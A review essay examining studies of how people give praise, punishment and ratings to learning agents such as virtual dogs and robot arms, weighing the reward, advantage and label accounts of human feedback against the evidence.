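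In Experiment 3b, trainers gave reward-maximizing dogs somewhat more reward for the correct steps nearer the house (p < 0.001). Ho and colleagues combine this with the result from 3a in their discussion, writing that people gave more reward to reward-maximizing learners in both experiments. But the 3a result compares two kinds of reward-maximizing learner, so it doesn't support that statement.

This question could be studied further without a new experiment. Each virtual dog followed a known learning algorithm, so, unlike with a real dog, anyone with the complete record of a training session could reconstruct its policy before every step and calculate the advantage of its next action. They could then test whether feedback followed the advantage within a single trainer's session, including for the steps back and the final step. The published analysis does not use the learners' policies in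 this way.

### What people assume about a Q-learner

Whether trainers adapt to a learner also depends on what they think it does with their feedback. *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (Chuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) studied this by giving people different learners and seeing which were easiest to teach. The study recruited 791 people through Mechanical Turk and analyzed data from 749.

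Each person trained three virtual dogs in turn, in a garden of four tiles in a row with the house at the right-hand end. The dog started on the tile next to the house, and the trainer had up to 40 steps to teach it to head right from every tile. This is hard because a dog that goes straight home never visits the other tiles. The best strategy is to teach the dog to walk left first, by rewarding steps away from the house or punishing steps toward it, and then to undo that lesson and teach it to go right. A computed optimal teacher needs 11 steps on average.

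Four groups trained Q-learners with discount factors of 0, 0.1, 0.45 or 0.9. All four had a learning rate of 0.9, so each new piece of feedback almost replaced the old value. Two other groups trained label learners, one that added up all the feedback for each action and one that averaged it. The researchers set these rates rather than estimating them from what trainers did, so the study measures trainers' assumptions only indirectly, through how successfully they trained the agents.

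| Learner | Dogs trained successfully, with live preview | Without live preview |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learner, γ = 0 | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| Q-learner, γ = 0.1 | 47.1% | 46.5% |
| Q-learner, γ = 0.45 | 36.9% | 35.2% |
| Q-learner, γ = 0.9 | 21.9% | 24.6% |
| Label learner, adds feedback | 30.1% | 33.3% |
| Label learner, averages feedback | 26.7% | 26.3% |

The type of learner made a clear difference (p < 0.001). People did best with the Q-learner that ignored future rewards. Chuang and colleagues infer that people assume a learner will be predictable and respond to immediate feedback.

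All the trainers had a "brain scanner" that displayed the value the dog gave to each action and its current plan for each tile, so they did not have to guess its policy from its behavior. Some trainers also had a live preview, which showed how the display would change as they moved the feedback slider, before they committed to a response. The preview made no significant difference to how many dogs people trained successfully (p = 0.42), but successful trainers who had it needed about two fewer steps on average. The experiment did not test whether seeing the dog's internal state helps, because every group had the scanner.

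Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) published a later version under the same title, with 305 people. Trainers succeeded with 56 percent of the dogs with γ = 0, 28 percent of those with γ = 0.9, and 35 percent of the label learners that added up feedback. This version appears to reanalyze part of the 2020 study's data, since the matching groups with live preview in that study also contain exactly 305 people, so it probably isn't independent confirmation. Its success rates are slightly higher, apparently because it includes dogs that learned faster than the optimal average, which the 2020 analysis left out as lucky.

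### Why label learners did worse here

Ho and colleagues had found label learners easier to teach than Q-learners, and the 2021 version acknowledges the conflict. Its explanation is that a label learner becomes harder to change once it is confident. Suppose a trainer gives treats (+1) three times for stepping left from some tile and then wants the dog to go right. A learner that adds up feedback has a total of +3 for left and 0 for right, so the trainer needs four shocks (−1 each) to bring left below right. For a Q-learner with γ = 0 and a learning rate of 0.9, the value of left is 0.999 after the three treats. A single scolding of −0.5 changes it to

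0.1 × 0.999 + 0.9 × (−0.5) ≈ −0.35

and the dog's plan changes at once.

This task therefore favors learners that can adapt to a trainer who praises an action early and punishes it later. The path task doesn't require such a reversal, so a label learner's long memory did no harm there.

Chuang and colleagues prove that a perfect teacher could train all these learners equally fast, and conclude that the differences must come from people's ideas about learners. The proof doesn't fully support this conclusion, because it lets the teacher give rewards of any size, while the slider only allowed rewards from −1 to +1. It also doesn't cover teachers who make mistakes. A learner that forgets old feedback is easier to correct after a mistake, whatever its trainer believes about it.

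### Feedback that changes because the lesson changes

The 2020 study also tested whether the order of a trainer's feedback mattered. For each trainer, the researchers created 1,000 simulated dogs that used Q-learning and gave them that trainer's feedback for each action on each tile, but in a random order. None of the simulated dogs learned to go home from every tile. Chuang and colleagues conclude that trainers "clearly adapted" their teaching as the dog learned.

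This doesn't contradict Ho and colleagues' conclusion. Trainers can change their feedback as a learner progresses without adjusting it to the learning algorithm. If a trainer rewards steps to the left until the dog reaches the far end and then punishes those steps, the feedback depends on the dog's policy. But it doesn't estimate the advantage, because a step away from the house doesn't help the dog get home. The trainer rewards that step to prepare the dog for the next lesson.

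The shuffling test is weaker evidence than the failure of every simulated dog suggests. Most real dogs failed too, and if feedback didn't work in its original order, we learn little from its failure in a random order. The simulated dogs could also wander onto different tiles from the real ones, so they might have failed even with unshuffled feedback, a comparison Chuang and colleagues do not report.

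The method would suit the *Pref-GUIDE* recordings if that comparison were added, because people in those recordings gave very different ratings to similar behavior. Shuffling each person's ratings of similar behavior should make little difference to an agent trained on them if the variation is only noise. But if people were adjusting their ratings to the agent's progress, a learner that can follow such changes should do worse after the shuffle.

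## Feedback to robots that make errors

In the garden tasks, every step was either right or wrong. A robot arm making a salad can miss the bowl, pour from an empty cup or add something inedible, and each mistake requires different help. Studies with such robots can test whether feedback depends on an agent's record in settings other than grid worlds. But a robot's mistake often changes what it has to do next, so it is harder to find cases where the robot takes the same action after two different histories.

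### Teaching a robot to make a salad

For *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics*, Huang, Sheidlower and colleagues (2024) made six videos, each about 20 seconds long, of a robot arm picking up cups of ingredients and pouring them into a mixing bowl. In two, the robot correctly added lettuce or tomatoes. In each of the other four, it made one mistake: it added dishwasher pods, poured from an empty cup, failed to grip the cup of tomatoes, or spilled onions outside the bowl.

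Every participant watched all six videos once, in an order that varied from person to person, and tried to help the robot do better. They could give up to five pieces of feedback per video and marked the stretch of video each one applied to. For each video, the 32 people in the forced-choice group could either evaluate the robot ("good" or "bad") or give it instructions such as "move to left" or "open gripper", but not both. The 30 people in the open-ended group typed whatever they liked.

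| Videos with an error, compared with correct ones | Forced choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Stretch of video marked | shorter (p < 0.001) | shorter (p = 0.043) |
| Kind of feedback | more instructions, fewer evaluations (p < 0.001) | longer comments (p < 0.001) |
| Time spent teaching | longer (p < 0.001) | no significant difference (p = 0.672) |

Participants also rated how badly the robot had done in each video. In the forced-choice group, worse ratings correlated with shorter stretches (rank correlation −0.29) and slightly more teaching time (0.14). In the open-ended group, they correlated only with slightly longer comments (0.12). Some of the extra time in the forced-choice group may be due to the teaching method people chose, since picking one of seven instructions takes longer than pressing "good" or "bad".

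The dishwasher pods were an exception. People rated this error the worst of the four, but they responded to it with a plain evaluation more often than they did to the others. One participant said that "it is not about movements, more like not knowing a concept", and a concept would be hard to teach through a series of arm movements. A few people in the open-ended group encouraged the robot after a failure by saying it would succeed next time. If a learner treated this encouragement as praise, it would wrongly conclude that missing the tomatoes was the right behavior.

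All these results compare different actions, so they show only that teaching as a whole changes when a robot makes errors. A trainer with a fixed standard, who says "good" to a correct pour and gives directions after a spill, would produce the same pattern. Everyone also saw the same four errors and two successes, so no group had reason to think its robot was better than another group's. The order of the videos varied, so the researchers could have checked whether people responded differently to the lettuce video when it came after an error, but they report no such comparison. They note that people may see an error differently if the robot is improving.

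Huang and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Chi and Malle, in which people gave social agents less instruction as the agents made fewer inappropriate responses. Having fewer mistakes to respond to could by itself explain the decline in instruction, as it could the falling feedback to Cobot.

### Mistakes that change the task

In *How Much Progress Did I Make?*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2024) had people rate a robot step by step while it made tea, so we can compare ratings of the last step after different earlier mistakes. One group of 18 people rated the robot's performance from 0 to 100, and another 18 estimated what percentage of the task was complete. Both groups watched the same five recorded runs in the same order.

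| Run | What went wrong | Average rating at the last step | Estimated completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | nothing | 95.1 | 91.5% |
| Imperfect | dropped the cup onto the table instead of placing it | 62.7 | 89.0% |
| Unaware | failed to pick up the stirrer and stirred without it | 23.1 | 61.3% |
| Corrected | stirred without the stirrer, then went back for it | 82.0 | 94.1% |
| Failure | dropped the cup at the beginning | 91.0 | 23.4% |

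The low rating for stirring without a stirrer doesn't show whether feedback is policy-dependent. The robot makes a familiar movement, but the movement achieves nothing without the tool. A trainer with a fixed standard can rate the same movement differently in different situations. The dog's position on the grid described its situation completely, but describing the robot's situation also requires knowing what is in the gripper and where the cup is.

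In the corrected run, the robot ended up holding the stirrer, as it did in the perfect run, but its last step scored 13 points lower. This comparison comes closer to testing the same action after a different history, but the evidence is weak. Although the difference was significant (p < 0.05), the Bayes factor of 2.01 was below the 3 that Yu and colleagues required for even moderate evidence. The lower score is also the opposite of what the advantage account predicts, which is that a good step should score higher when the robot has just shown it makes mistakes. People may have been rating the whole run, including the wasted effort. There was also almost no room for higher ratings, since the perfect run already scored 95.

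In the failed run, the early drop had ruined most of the task, and the other group put completion at 23 percent, yet the last step scored 91. The people who rated that step seem to have judged the movement by itself, with little regard for the earlier mistake or for whether the movement still served a purpose.

### A competent robot and an incompetent one

*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest robot counterpart to the experiment with three histories. Sixty people each supervised a robot arm through 64 attempts to put a colored shape into the hole of the same color. They could take hold of the arm and guide it if they thought it was going wrong. They believed that the robot was learning from them and that they would earn more if it succeeded more often, but its movements followed a plan and everyone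 received the full payment.

For half the participants, the robot was competent, with 48 planned successes and 16 planned failures. For the other half, it had 16 planned successes and 48 planned failures. In both groups, the robot headed for a hole of the wrong color in half of the planned failures and missed the holes altogether in the rest. The researchers also varied how the arm moved: directly, in a way that exaggerated where it was going, or in a way that hid where it was going.

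This design does compare similar actions after different histories. People stopped the competent robot earlier than the incompetent one, although Wang and colleagues had expected them to trust it and let it continue for longer. When the arm moved directly, the competent robot had 14 percent of its path left when people corrected it, and the incompetent robot had 5 percent. When the arm exaggerated its direction, the figures were 16 and 4 percent. The researchers suggest that people expect more from a good robot and give a bad one "the benefit of the doubt".

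They also report that people left more of the incompetent robot's planned failures uncorrected, which would fit the same explanation. But the published numbers for this result are inconsistent.

| | Competent robot | Incompetent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Planned failures that people did not correct, as published | 2.8% | 11.3% |
| Share of uncorrected attempts that were planned failures, as published | 7.1% | 4.1% |
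| The same share, calculated from the other published rates | about 1% | about 26% |

People missed 11.3 percent of the incompetent robot's 48 planned failures, or 5.4. They also left about 15.7 of its 16 planned successes uncorrected. Planned failures should therefore make up 5.4 of about 21 uncorrected attempts, or 26 percent, but the published figure is 4.1 percent.

The numbers fit much better if someone switched the labels of the first two rows. Missing 4.1 percent of the incompetent robot's 48 failures would mean about 2 missed failures among its 18 uncorrected attempts, or 11 percent. Missing 7.1 percent of the competent robot's 16 failures would mean about 1.1 among 44, or 2.5 percent. Both results are close to the figures in the first row. If so, people overlooked a larger share of the competent robot's failures than of the incompetent robot's, as the researchers had originally predicted.

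The same mistake may affect the finding that people made more unnecessary corrections to the competent robot (9.8 percent, compared with 2.0). If these figures are in fact the share of corrections that were unnecessary, they are weak evidence about people's standards. If someone needlessly corrected 3.5 percent of each robot's good moves, about 10 percent of their corrections to the competent robot would be unnecessary, compared with 1 percent for the incompetent one, because the competent robot makes more good moves and fewer bad ones. Only the researchers' data can settle this. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026), by the same group, repeats the claim that people sometimes correct a more competent robot unnecessarily.

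This leaves the timing of the corrections as the main evidence that people were stricter with the better robot. The difference is large, but the statistical tests treat about 1,950 corrections from 60 people as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. People also had to push the incompetent robot's arm three times as often, and they may have learned to wait until a push was clearly necessary. Correcting the better robot early could reflect higher standards, but it could also mean that people paid closer attention because they had less to do.

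Each robot's skill also stayed the same throughout, so the experiment cannot show whether one trainer would become stricter as a robot improved.

### What people say to a robot

People may also adjust what they say to a robot based on its past performance. In *How people talk when teaching a robot*, Kim, Leyzberg and colleagues (2008) studied people's unscripted speech to a robotic dinosaur as it chose toy buildings to knock down. The teachers often spoke with intense emotion, and what they said varied with how the robot had performed so far. Kim and colleagues conclude that these findings contradict two common assumptions in reinforcement learning: that the reward for an action stays the same over time, and that it does not depend on what came before.

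If people responded differently to the same choice depending on what the robot had done before, this is the stronger kind of evidence. But the finding covers everything people said, and much of that was not a judgment. Kim and colleagues distinguish direction, given before the robot acts, from guidance, given as it shows what it is about to do, and feedback, given after it has acted. A teacher who gives more directions after several mistakes could still judge each finished action by a fixed standard.

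### Faces that become less expressive

*REACT* (Candon, Georgiou and colleagues, 2024) presents two sets of recordings that include people's facial reactions to a robot and their explicit feedback. In the first, 72 people each played six games of Space Invaders with a small humanoid robot. The person and the robot each defended one side of the screen, and the person could press keys to give the robot feedback.

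The robot never came to help in games 1 and 2. It came three times in each of games 3 and 4, and once in each of games 5 and 6, after clearing its own side. Software measured how strongly people's facial muscles moved during these visits. Faces were more expressive during every visit in games 3 and 4 than during those in games 5 and 6. They were also more expressive during the first visit of game 3 than during the last visit of game 4.

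Candon and colleagues think this suggests that people react differently to similar behavior depending on when it happens. But the visits were not that similar. In the last two games, the robot helped only after finishing its own work, so the situation on the screen was different and people may have found the help less impressive. Everyone also played the games in the same order, so time alone could explain the change. The closest comparison would be between the first visits of games 3 and 4, and the researchers do not describe a difference there.

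The second set helps show how people's reactions can change with time alone. A robot photographer took six pictures of each of 40 people. Before each picture it took four actions, such as telling a joke, asking the person to smile or turning its head. It chose these by weighted chance, so it was not getting better at its job. People still became slightly less expressive over the 24 actions, although the trend was weak. Within each group of four actions, they tended to become more expressive as the picture approached, which fatigue alone would not explain.

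Facial reactions can therefore fade even if a robot learns nothing, perhaps because its behavior is no longer new. We also can't treat a less expressive face as weaker praise, because the measure adds up all facial movement and a scowl counts as much as a smile. Candon and colleagues analyze only the faces, although the recordings also contain direct judgments of the robots, as key presses in the game and ratings in the photography task. We therefore can't tell from their results whether people's praise or criticism changed.

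### Moving from one robot to another

Experience with one robot can also affect how people judge another. In *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025), each participant critiqued a cute robot and a plainer one in turn. On average, they rated the first robot they saw 3.86 overall and the second 3.35. The researchers suspect that people used the first robot as a baseline for the second.

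A baseline should help some robots and hurt others, depending on what came before, so it doesn't easily explain why participants rated the second robot lower on average. Disappointment, tiredness or technical trouble could also lower the second rating, and the robot's gripper did break for some participants. The cuteness ratings fit a baseline better. The cute robot scored 4.29 when it came second and 3.71 when it came first, as expected if it looked cuter compared with the plain one. But that difference is smaller than the typical spread of ratings among people who saw it first. Participants also rated whole robots, and cuteness has nothing to do with skill, so the study provides little evidence about how people judge an action.

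### Robots that learn, and robots that only seem to

Few of these robots learned from their trainers. *Robots and Children that Learn Together* (Tarakli, Vinanzi and colleagues, 2025) studied a robot that did, in an ordinary British classroom. Children aged eight and nine taught it either French words for parts of the body or the rules for French words such as "le" and "la". The robot guessed at first, and the child marked each answer right or wrong. It learned from these marks using TAMER.

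The children's marks were correct 89 percent of the time in the vocabulary game and 74 percent in the grammar game. Over the vocabulary game's 15 rounds, the median time per round fell from 12.6 seconds in the first five to 9.3 seconds in the last five, and the children consulted the help panel less.

The children's teaching clearly changed overall, but they were also practicing their French and getting used to the buttons, so they may have become faster for reasons unrelated to the robot's progress. Their judgments also had little room to depend on the robot's policy, because an answer in a vocabulary quiz is right or wrong however well the robot has been doing, and the children could not give partial credit or stronger praise for an improvement. With this kind of task and buttons, feedback will look like labels of correctness even if the same children would praise a struggling learner more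 generously in other circumstances.

A robot that only seems to learn can also change how people teach. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviews 20 studies of people teaching robots. In some of them the robot did not learn, but its scripted movements or gaze direction made it look responsive, and people exaggerated their demonstrations and changed their timing as a result. The review is selective, and these changes were in how people demonstrated a task rather than in how they judged the robot.

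Among recent work, the recordings used in *Pref-GUIDE* suit this question better than any of these robot studies, although they involve software agents. People rated each agent continuously on a scale from −1 to 1 while it learned, for five minutes in one game and ten in each of the other two. The agents learned from the games' own rewards as well as from the ratings, so an agent could improve even if its trainer rated it poorly. The agent's progress is therefore easier to separate from its trainer's habits than when the trainer is the only source of reward. Researchers could compare the ratings of similar moves by trainers who had been rating for the same length of time but whose agents differed in skill.

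## How trainers differ from one another

If the average reward for a correct step falls by half, every trainer may have halved their praise, or half of the trainers may have stopped praising while the rest didn't change. An agent that expects praise to fade would work for every trainer in the first case but misread half of them in the second. Trainers also differ from the start in how they use praise, punishment and silence, and these habits can be mistaken for reactions to the agent's progress.

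### Four training strategies

In *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2014), volunteers trained a virtual dog to chase rats out of a cornfield. Every two seconds, a rat appeared at one of 12 points around the edge of the screen, and the dog ran up, down, left or right. The trainer could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing, and ended the session when the dog seemed to have learned enough or stopped learning. Some volunteers were university students, and others belonged to online dog-training groups.

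Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, added experiments with Mechanical Turk workers and sorted the training sessions by strategy:

- Balanced trainers respond to more than half of the dog's correct actions and more than half of its mistakes.
- Reward-focused trainers respond to most correct actions but ignore most mistakes.
- Punishment-focused trainers respond to most mistakes but ignore most correct actions.
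- Inactive trainers ignore most of both.

*Language and Policy Learning from Human-delivered Feedback* (Peng, Loftin and colleagues, 2015) used similar categories for 30 Mechanical Turk workers. The workers taught a virtual dog to carry out commands in a house, such as moving a blue chair to the purple room.

| Strategy | Volunteers, rat task (227 sessions) | Paid workers, rat task (519 sessions) | Paid workers, house task (307 sessions) |
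|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 41% | 86% | 2% |
| Reward-focused | 55% | 11% | 4% |
| Punishment-focused | 3% | 1% | 14% |
| Inactive | 1% | 2% | 81% |

These are shares of sessions, not people. The 2014 report calls the 227 volunteer sessions "participants", but only about 100 people completed any training, which means many of them were counted more than once.

Both groups of paid workers came from the same online marketplace, yet one was mostly balanced and the other mostly silent, so a trainer's strategy depends heavily on the task. In the house, the dog planned its own route and often did the right thing without feedback. The researchers also counted every step, so a trainer who waited until the dog reached the purple room and then praised it once would count as inactive.

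In the first volunteer study, people who had trained more real dogs were more likely to be reward-focused (p < 0.05), as expected given that many dog trainers avoid punishment. The second volunteer study included only four people who had never trained a dog, too few to test the difference well.

The agent's appearance made little difference to how often trainers were reward-focused. Paid workers were reward-focused in 14 percent of sessions with a dog, 10 percent with a robot, 9 percent with a snake and 12 percent with an arrow. A cry of pain may have mattered more. When the dog cried out after each punishment, 24 percent of sessions were reward-focused, compared with 13 percent when it was silent. Loftin and colleagues found no significant difference in their own tests, which split these sessions by the size of the bonus. They also could not tell which workers had their speakers on.

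### What silence means

A trainer may stay silent after a good action because the agent already does it, as diminishing returns would predict. But a punishment-focused trainer is silent after good actions from the start of training, and a reward-focused trainer uses silence to signal that an action was wrong.

Loftin and colleagues' model makes it possible to calculate how much this matters. Let μ₊ be the chance that a trainer stays silent after a step they consider right, μ₋ the chance that they stay silent after one they consider wrong, and ε the chance that they misjudge the step. Then

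P(silence | right step) = (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

P(silence | wrong step) = εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋

In one set of simulations, the researchers modeled a reward-focused trainer with μ₊ = 0.1, μ₋ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05. This trainer is silent after 14 percent of right steps and 86 percent of wrong ones, so each silence divides the odds that the step was right by about six. Praise multiplies those odds by 19, because the trainer misjudges only one step in 20.

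Suppose a dog takes the same step nine times. The trainer praises it the first three times and is silent the next six. The table shows what a learner would conclude if it started with even odds that the step is right.

| What the learner assumes about the trainer | What it takes silence to mean | Chance that the step is right |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-focused | probably wrong | 11% |
| Balanced (μ₊ = μ₋ = 0.1) | nothing | over 99.9% |
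| Punishment-focused (μ₊ = 0.9, μ₋ = 0.1) | probably right | over 99.9% |

If this trainer's praise faded as the dog improved, a learner that assumed a reward-focused strategy would abandon a step it had mastered. The model can't represent fading praise because it keeps μ₊ constant throughout the session. This exact sequence has a probability below one in a thousand under each of the three fixed strategies, so the change from praise to silence suggests that the trainer's behavior shifted. A researcher who saw only the last six steps couldn't tell this trainer from one who never praised.

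In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015), Cederborg, Grover and colleagues tested how best to interpret real people's silence. Their 26 volunteers watched recorded games of Pac-Man and pressed one key for a good move and another for a bad one. On average, they were silent 30 percent of the time. The researchers then used each person's judgments to help train an agent to play, and the agent did better when it treated silence as approval.

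The experimenters also tried to change what volunteers meant by silence. They told half of them that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the other half that it would take silence to mean it could have done better. All the volunteers then judged the earlier games again, mirrored so that they would look new. Even with volunteers who had been told that silence meant disapproval, the agent learned more by treating it as approval.

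Treating silence as approval would help an agent even if people fell silent at random, because the recorded moves were better than random play. An agent that treated every recorded move as good beat one that treated them all as bad. People may naturally go quiet when they are satisfied, but the benefit of treating silence as approval doesn't show that they do. Cederborg and colleagues suggest interpreting silence differently for each teacher, but they report results only for groups.

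### Changes in strategy during training

Loftin and colleagues compared the first and second halves of each volunteer session to see whether trainers changed strategy. The strategy stayed the same in 198 of the 227 sessions (87 percent). In 12, a reward-focused trainer became balanced and began to punish most mistakes. The researchers suggest these trainers may have been trying to protect what the dog had learned. In six, a balanced trainer became reward-focused.

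A trainer whose feedback shows diminishing returns would respond to most correct actions in the first half of a session and ignore most of them in the second. By my count of the published figures, this happened in only 5 of the 216 sessions that began with frequent responses to correct actions.

 

The sessions provide weak evidence against diminishing returns because they left little time for a correct action to become routine. Trainers usually stopped once the dog seemed to know the task. Rewards also came in only one strength, so trainers could not give weaker praise. In addition, a trainer who went from rewarding every correct action to rewarding 60 percent of them would not count as having changed.

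Two trainers described adjusting their feedback as the dog improved. One rewarded every correct response at first and later "implemented random reward for correct responses", which is close to diminishing returns. The other overlooked mistakes while the dog was new to the task and punished them once it had learned what to do. Because one changed how they rewarded and the other changed how they punished, an average over the two would not describe either trainer accurately.

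In the house task, trainers could repeat a command until they were satisfied. They repeated commands in 54 of the 180 tasks, and their feedback decreased over the repetitions in 38 of these (70 percent). In 21 tasks the trainer changed strategy, usually to staying mostly silent. Peng and colleagues think people stop teaching once the agent succeeds and then only test it. They report that the dog had reached its goal before 84 percent of the reductions in feedback. But the dogs learned the command in 90 percent of all tasks, so most repetitions would have followed a success anyway.

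Many of these trainers went from punishing most mistakes to ignoring most of them. The advantage account predicts the opposite, because it implies that trainers should respond more harshly to a mistake by a well-trained dog. However, a dog that has learned its task makes few mistakes, so a handful of missed punishments could change a trainer's category.

### Differences between trainers when there is no history

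Trainers differ even when they know nothing about an agent's past. In Experiment 1a, Ho and colleagues had 39 people judge 24 single moves on the garden grid, one for every possible step from every tile. A different dog made each move, so the trainers had no earlier behavior to compare it with.

The researchers grouped people whose 22 responses were most alike, leaving out the two moves that began inside the house. Two large groups emerged:

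- 15 people rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones, as the label account predicts.
- 16 people judged where the dog ended up. They rewarded any step onto the path, even one that led away from the house, and punished steps into the garden.

The other eight fell into smaller groups. Most of the 16 trainers had understood the task, since 11 had written beforehand that the dog should go to the house. Ho and colleagues suggest that these trainers may have wanted to teach the dog to stay on the path before teaching it the whole route, or may have assumed that the dog thought in terms of path and garden.

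Trainers' habits of judging either position or correctness complicate the experiment with three histories, in which some trainers praised the improving dog's detour and others punished it. The detour stayed on permitted tiles, so a trainer who judges position would praise it and one who judges correctness would punish it, whatever the dog had done before. A mixture of these trainers could explain the disagreement within that group, but it would not easily explain the difference between groups, because random assignment should have put a similar mixture in each.

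Fixed personal standards also appear in *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies* (Georgiou, Wang and colleagues, 2025). In this study, 36 people scored a robot from 1 to 10 as it played the card game Set. The robot had to find the only valid set of three cards among 12. When it failed, people could give partial credit for the number of correct cards it picked, or for how many of the cards' four features (number, shape, color and shading) fitted the rules.

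The researchers fitted a formula to each person's scores. Seven people gave significant weight only to the features, nine only to the correct cards, and 20 to both. On average, the formulas explained 84 percent of the variation in a person's scores without any information about the robot's earlier performance. This is limited evidence against policy dependence, because more than half of the overall variation came from the gap between successes, which nearly always scored 10, and failures, which averaged 4.2. The participants also knew that the robot would not learn from them during the session, so they had less reason to think about its progress.

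### When there is more than one right way

The label account assumes that a trainer has a target policy, but two trainers with the same goal may have different targets. Sahni, Harrison and colleagues (2016), in *Policy Shaping in Domains with Multiple Optimal Policies*, asked 10 graduate students to give feedback to an agent on two grids, each with two equally good routes to the goal. On one grid, the routes looked the same and no student preferred either. On the other, one route ran beside pits, and six students said they had favored the safer route, while four had no preference.

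A step along the riskier route could therefore earn praise from one trainer and punishment from another, with neither making a mistake. One student with no preference said the feedback "was based on its [agent's] first action". If this student meant that they encouraged whichever route the agent had started on, the agent's behavior determined the target they trained it toward, whereas in the advantage account it sets the baseline for judging each action. These are recollections from interviews after the task, and Sahni and colleagues do not report whether they matched the students' actual feedback.

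### How consistent numerical ratings are

Differential feedback means giving larger responses to larger improvements, so testing for it requires ratings that mean roughly the same thing each time. Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, tested this consistency with 90 Mechanical Turk workers. Each worker watched 200 three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a button. Nobody told them that the second hundred clips were identical to the first. Half of the workers rated each clip "good" or "bad", and the other half rated it from 0 to 10.

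The table compares how often people agreed with their own earlier rating to how often they would have agreed by choosing answers at random, with each answer equally likely.

| Type of agreement | People's ratings | Random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Same choice of "good" or "bad" | 76.3% | 50% |
| Same number from 0 to 10 | 25.2% | 9% |
| Within one point | 58.2% | 26% |
| Within two points | 77.7% | 40% |

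The ratings carry information, but a single rating is unreliable. These rates imply that two ratings of the same clip typically differ by about two points. A researcher would therefore need about 16 pairs of ratings for a one-point change in one trainer's standard to be twice its standard error. Most experiments collect far fewer ratings of the same action from each person.

Ratings also drifted. Of the 45 people who used the numerical scale, 25 rated the robot more than half a point higher on average the second time, and 16 rated it more than half a point lower. The robot's behavior was identical both times, so a researcher who saw only the ratings might wrongly conclude that those 16 had raised their standards as the robot improved. However, more people drifted up than down, so this kind of drift does not readily explain why average rewards fell in the scripted-dog experiments.

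In Ho and colleagues' Experiment 1a, people could choose any position on a slider, but 79 percent of responses were within 0.05 of one of the five marked points, so the slider added less precision than it seems to. In a follow-up with 80 people, the researchers made the labels all physical (shock, tap, rub and biscuit) or all verbal, and found no significant difference in the responses (p = 0.32). If the scripted dog's trainers used their slider in the same way, the smooth decline in their average reward may average together sudden drops from treats to praise that happened on different days for different people.

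### How many trainers adjust to the agent

None of these studies reports what share of trainers give policy-dependent feedback. In the experiment with three histories, each trainer saw only one, so someone who scolded the detour might have scolded it after any of the three. The experiment shows that some trainers adjust their feedback, but it can't identify or count them.

The scripted-dog experiments followed each person for many days, and their published statistics allow a rough estimate of how many people reduced their rewards. The estimate relies on the standard error of the average decline, which depends on how much individuals varied. If individual declines followed a bell curve, about one trainer in four in the shorter experiment and one in six in the longer one would have shown no decline. But some of that variation is noise in people's ratings, and the real distribution may not be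 a bell curve. Even a correct count of the people who reduced their rewards would include some who did so because they were bored.

Existing recordings could provide a better answer. In the Set study, the robot made the same kind of mistake on four boards: a choice with no correct cards but three features that fitted the rules. This was its first attempt on two boards, but on a third it came after steady improvement, and on the fourth after the robot had been losing correct cards. Every participant scored all four choices, so the researchers could check whether each person's scores depended on what came before, although with so few ratings they could detect only large effects.

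Loftin and colleagues' recordings would also help separate policy dependence from fatigue, because many people trained several dogs in a row and each dog started untrained. A tired or bored trainer would probably praise the second dog as little as they had praised the first one at the end, whereas a trainer responding to the dog's ability would praise generously again, then less as the new dog learned.

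## How well the reward, advantage and label accounts fit the data

As of December 2026, no published study appears to fit two or more of these accounts to the same record of praise and punishment and compare how well they predict it. Ho and colleagues compared two formal models, but both describe learners, and the researchers left models that predict trainers' behavior for future work.

To compare the accounts, a researcher would turn each one into a formula for the expected response, allow for some random variation, and calculate the likelihood, which is how probable the formula makes the responses that trainers actually gave. The reward account needs a separate number for every possible step, or 24 on Ho and colleagues' garden grid. The label account needs two numbers, one for right steps and one for wrong ones. The advantage account can use a single scale factor, but only after the researcher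 has assumed how trainers value the task and how quickly they notice a change in the agent's policy. A formula with more adjustable numbers fits more easily, so the fair test is how well each formula predicts responses left out of the fitting.

The agent's policy would also have to change during the recording, because under a fixed policy each action's advantage is also fixed, and the reward account can match it exactly.

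### The main findings against the three accounts

Until someone does this, we can only check the accounts against one finding at a time. The table uses the simplest version of each account. "Silent" means that the account is consistent with both the finding and its opposite.

| Finding | Reward account | Advantage account | Label account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for the same correct step fall over many days | contradicted | predicted | contradicted |
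| Rewards stay well above zero after a week of perfect behavior | predicted | contradicted | predicted |
| Rewards seem to keep falling after the dog is perfect | contradicted | contradicted | contradicted |
| Rewards fall faster when the dog makes no random steps | contradicted | predicted | contradicted |
| Trainers praise a detour after bad behavior and punish it after good behavior | contradicted | predicted | contradicted |
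| Trainers punish a dog for repeating its usual detour | silent | contradicted | predicted |
| Tetris players give more praise than punishment in total | silent | contradicted | silent |
| Responses to the six steps of a loop add up to net praise | silent | contradicted | predicted |
| With no history to go on, some people reward steps that lead away from the house | silent | silent | contradicted |

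The loop is a bigger problem for the advantage account than it may seem. If a step always leads to the same place and later points count in full, the advantage of the step is the points it earns plus the change in state value:

A(s,a) = r + V(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the points earned and s′ is the state the step leads to. When a dog walks in a loop, summing the advantages adds and subtracts each state's value once, so only the points earned remain. Walking through the garden earns at most zero points. Trainers whose feedback matched the advantage could therefore never give net praise for the loop, whatever policy they thought the dog had, unless they changed their minds about that policy partway through. Yet people's responses to the loop added up to net praise, even after eight days with one improving dog.

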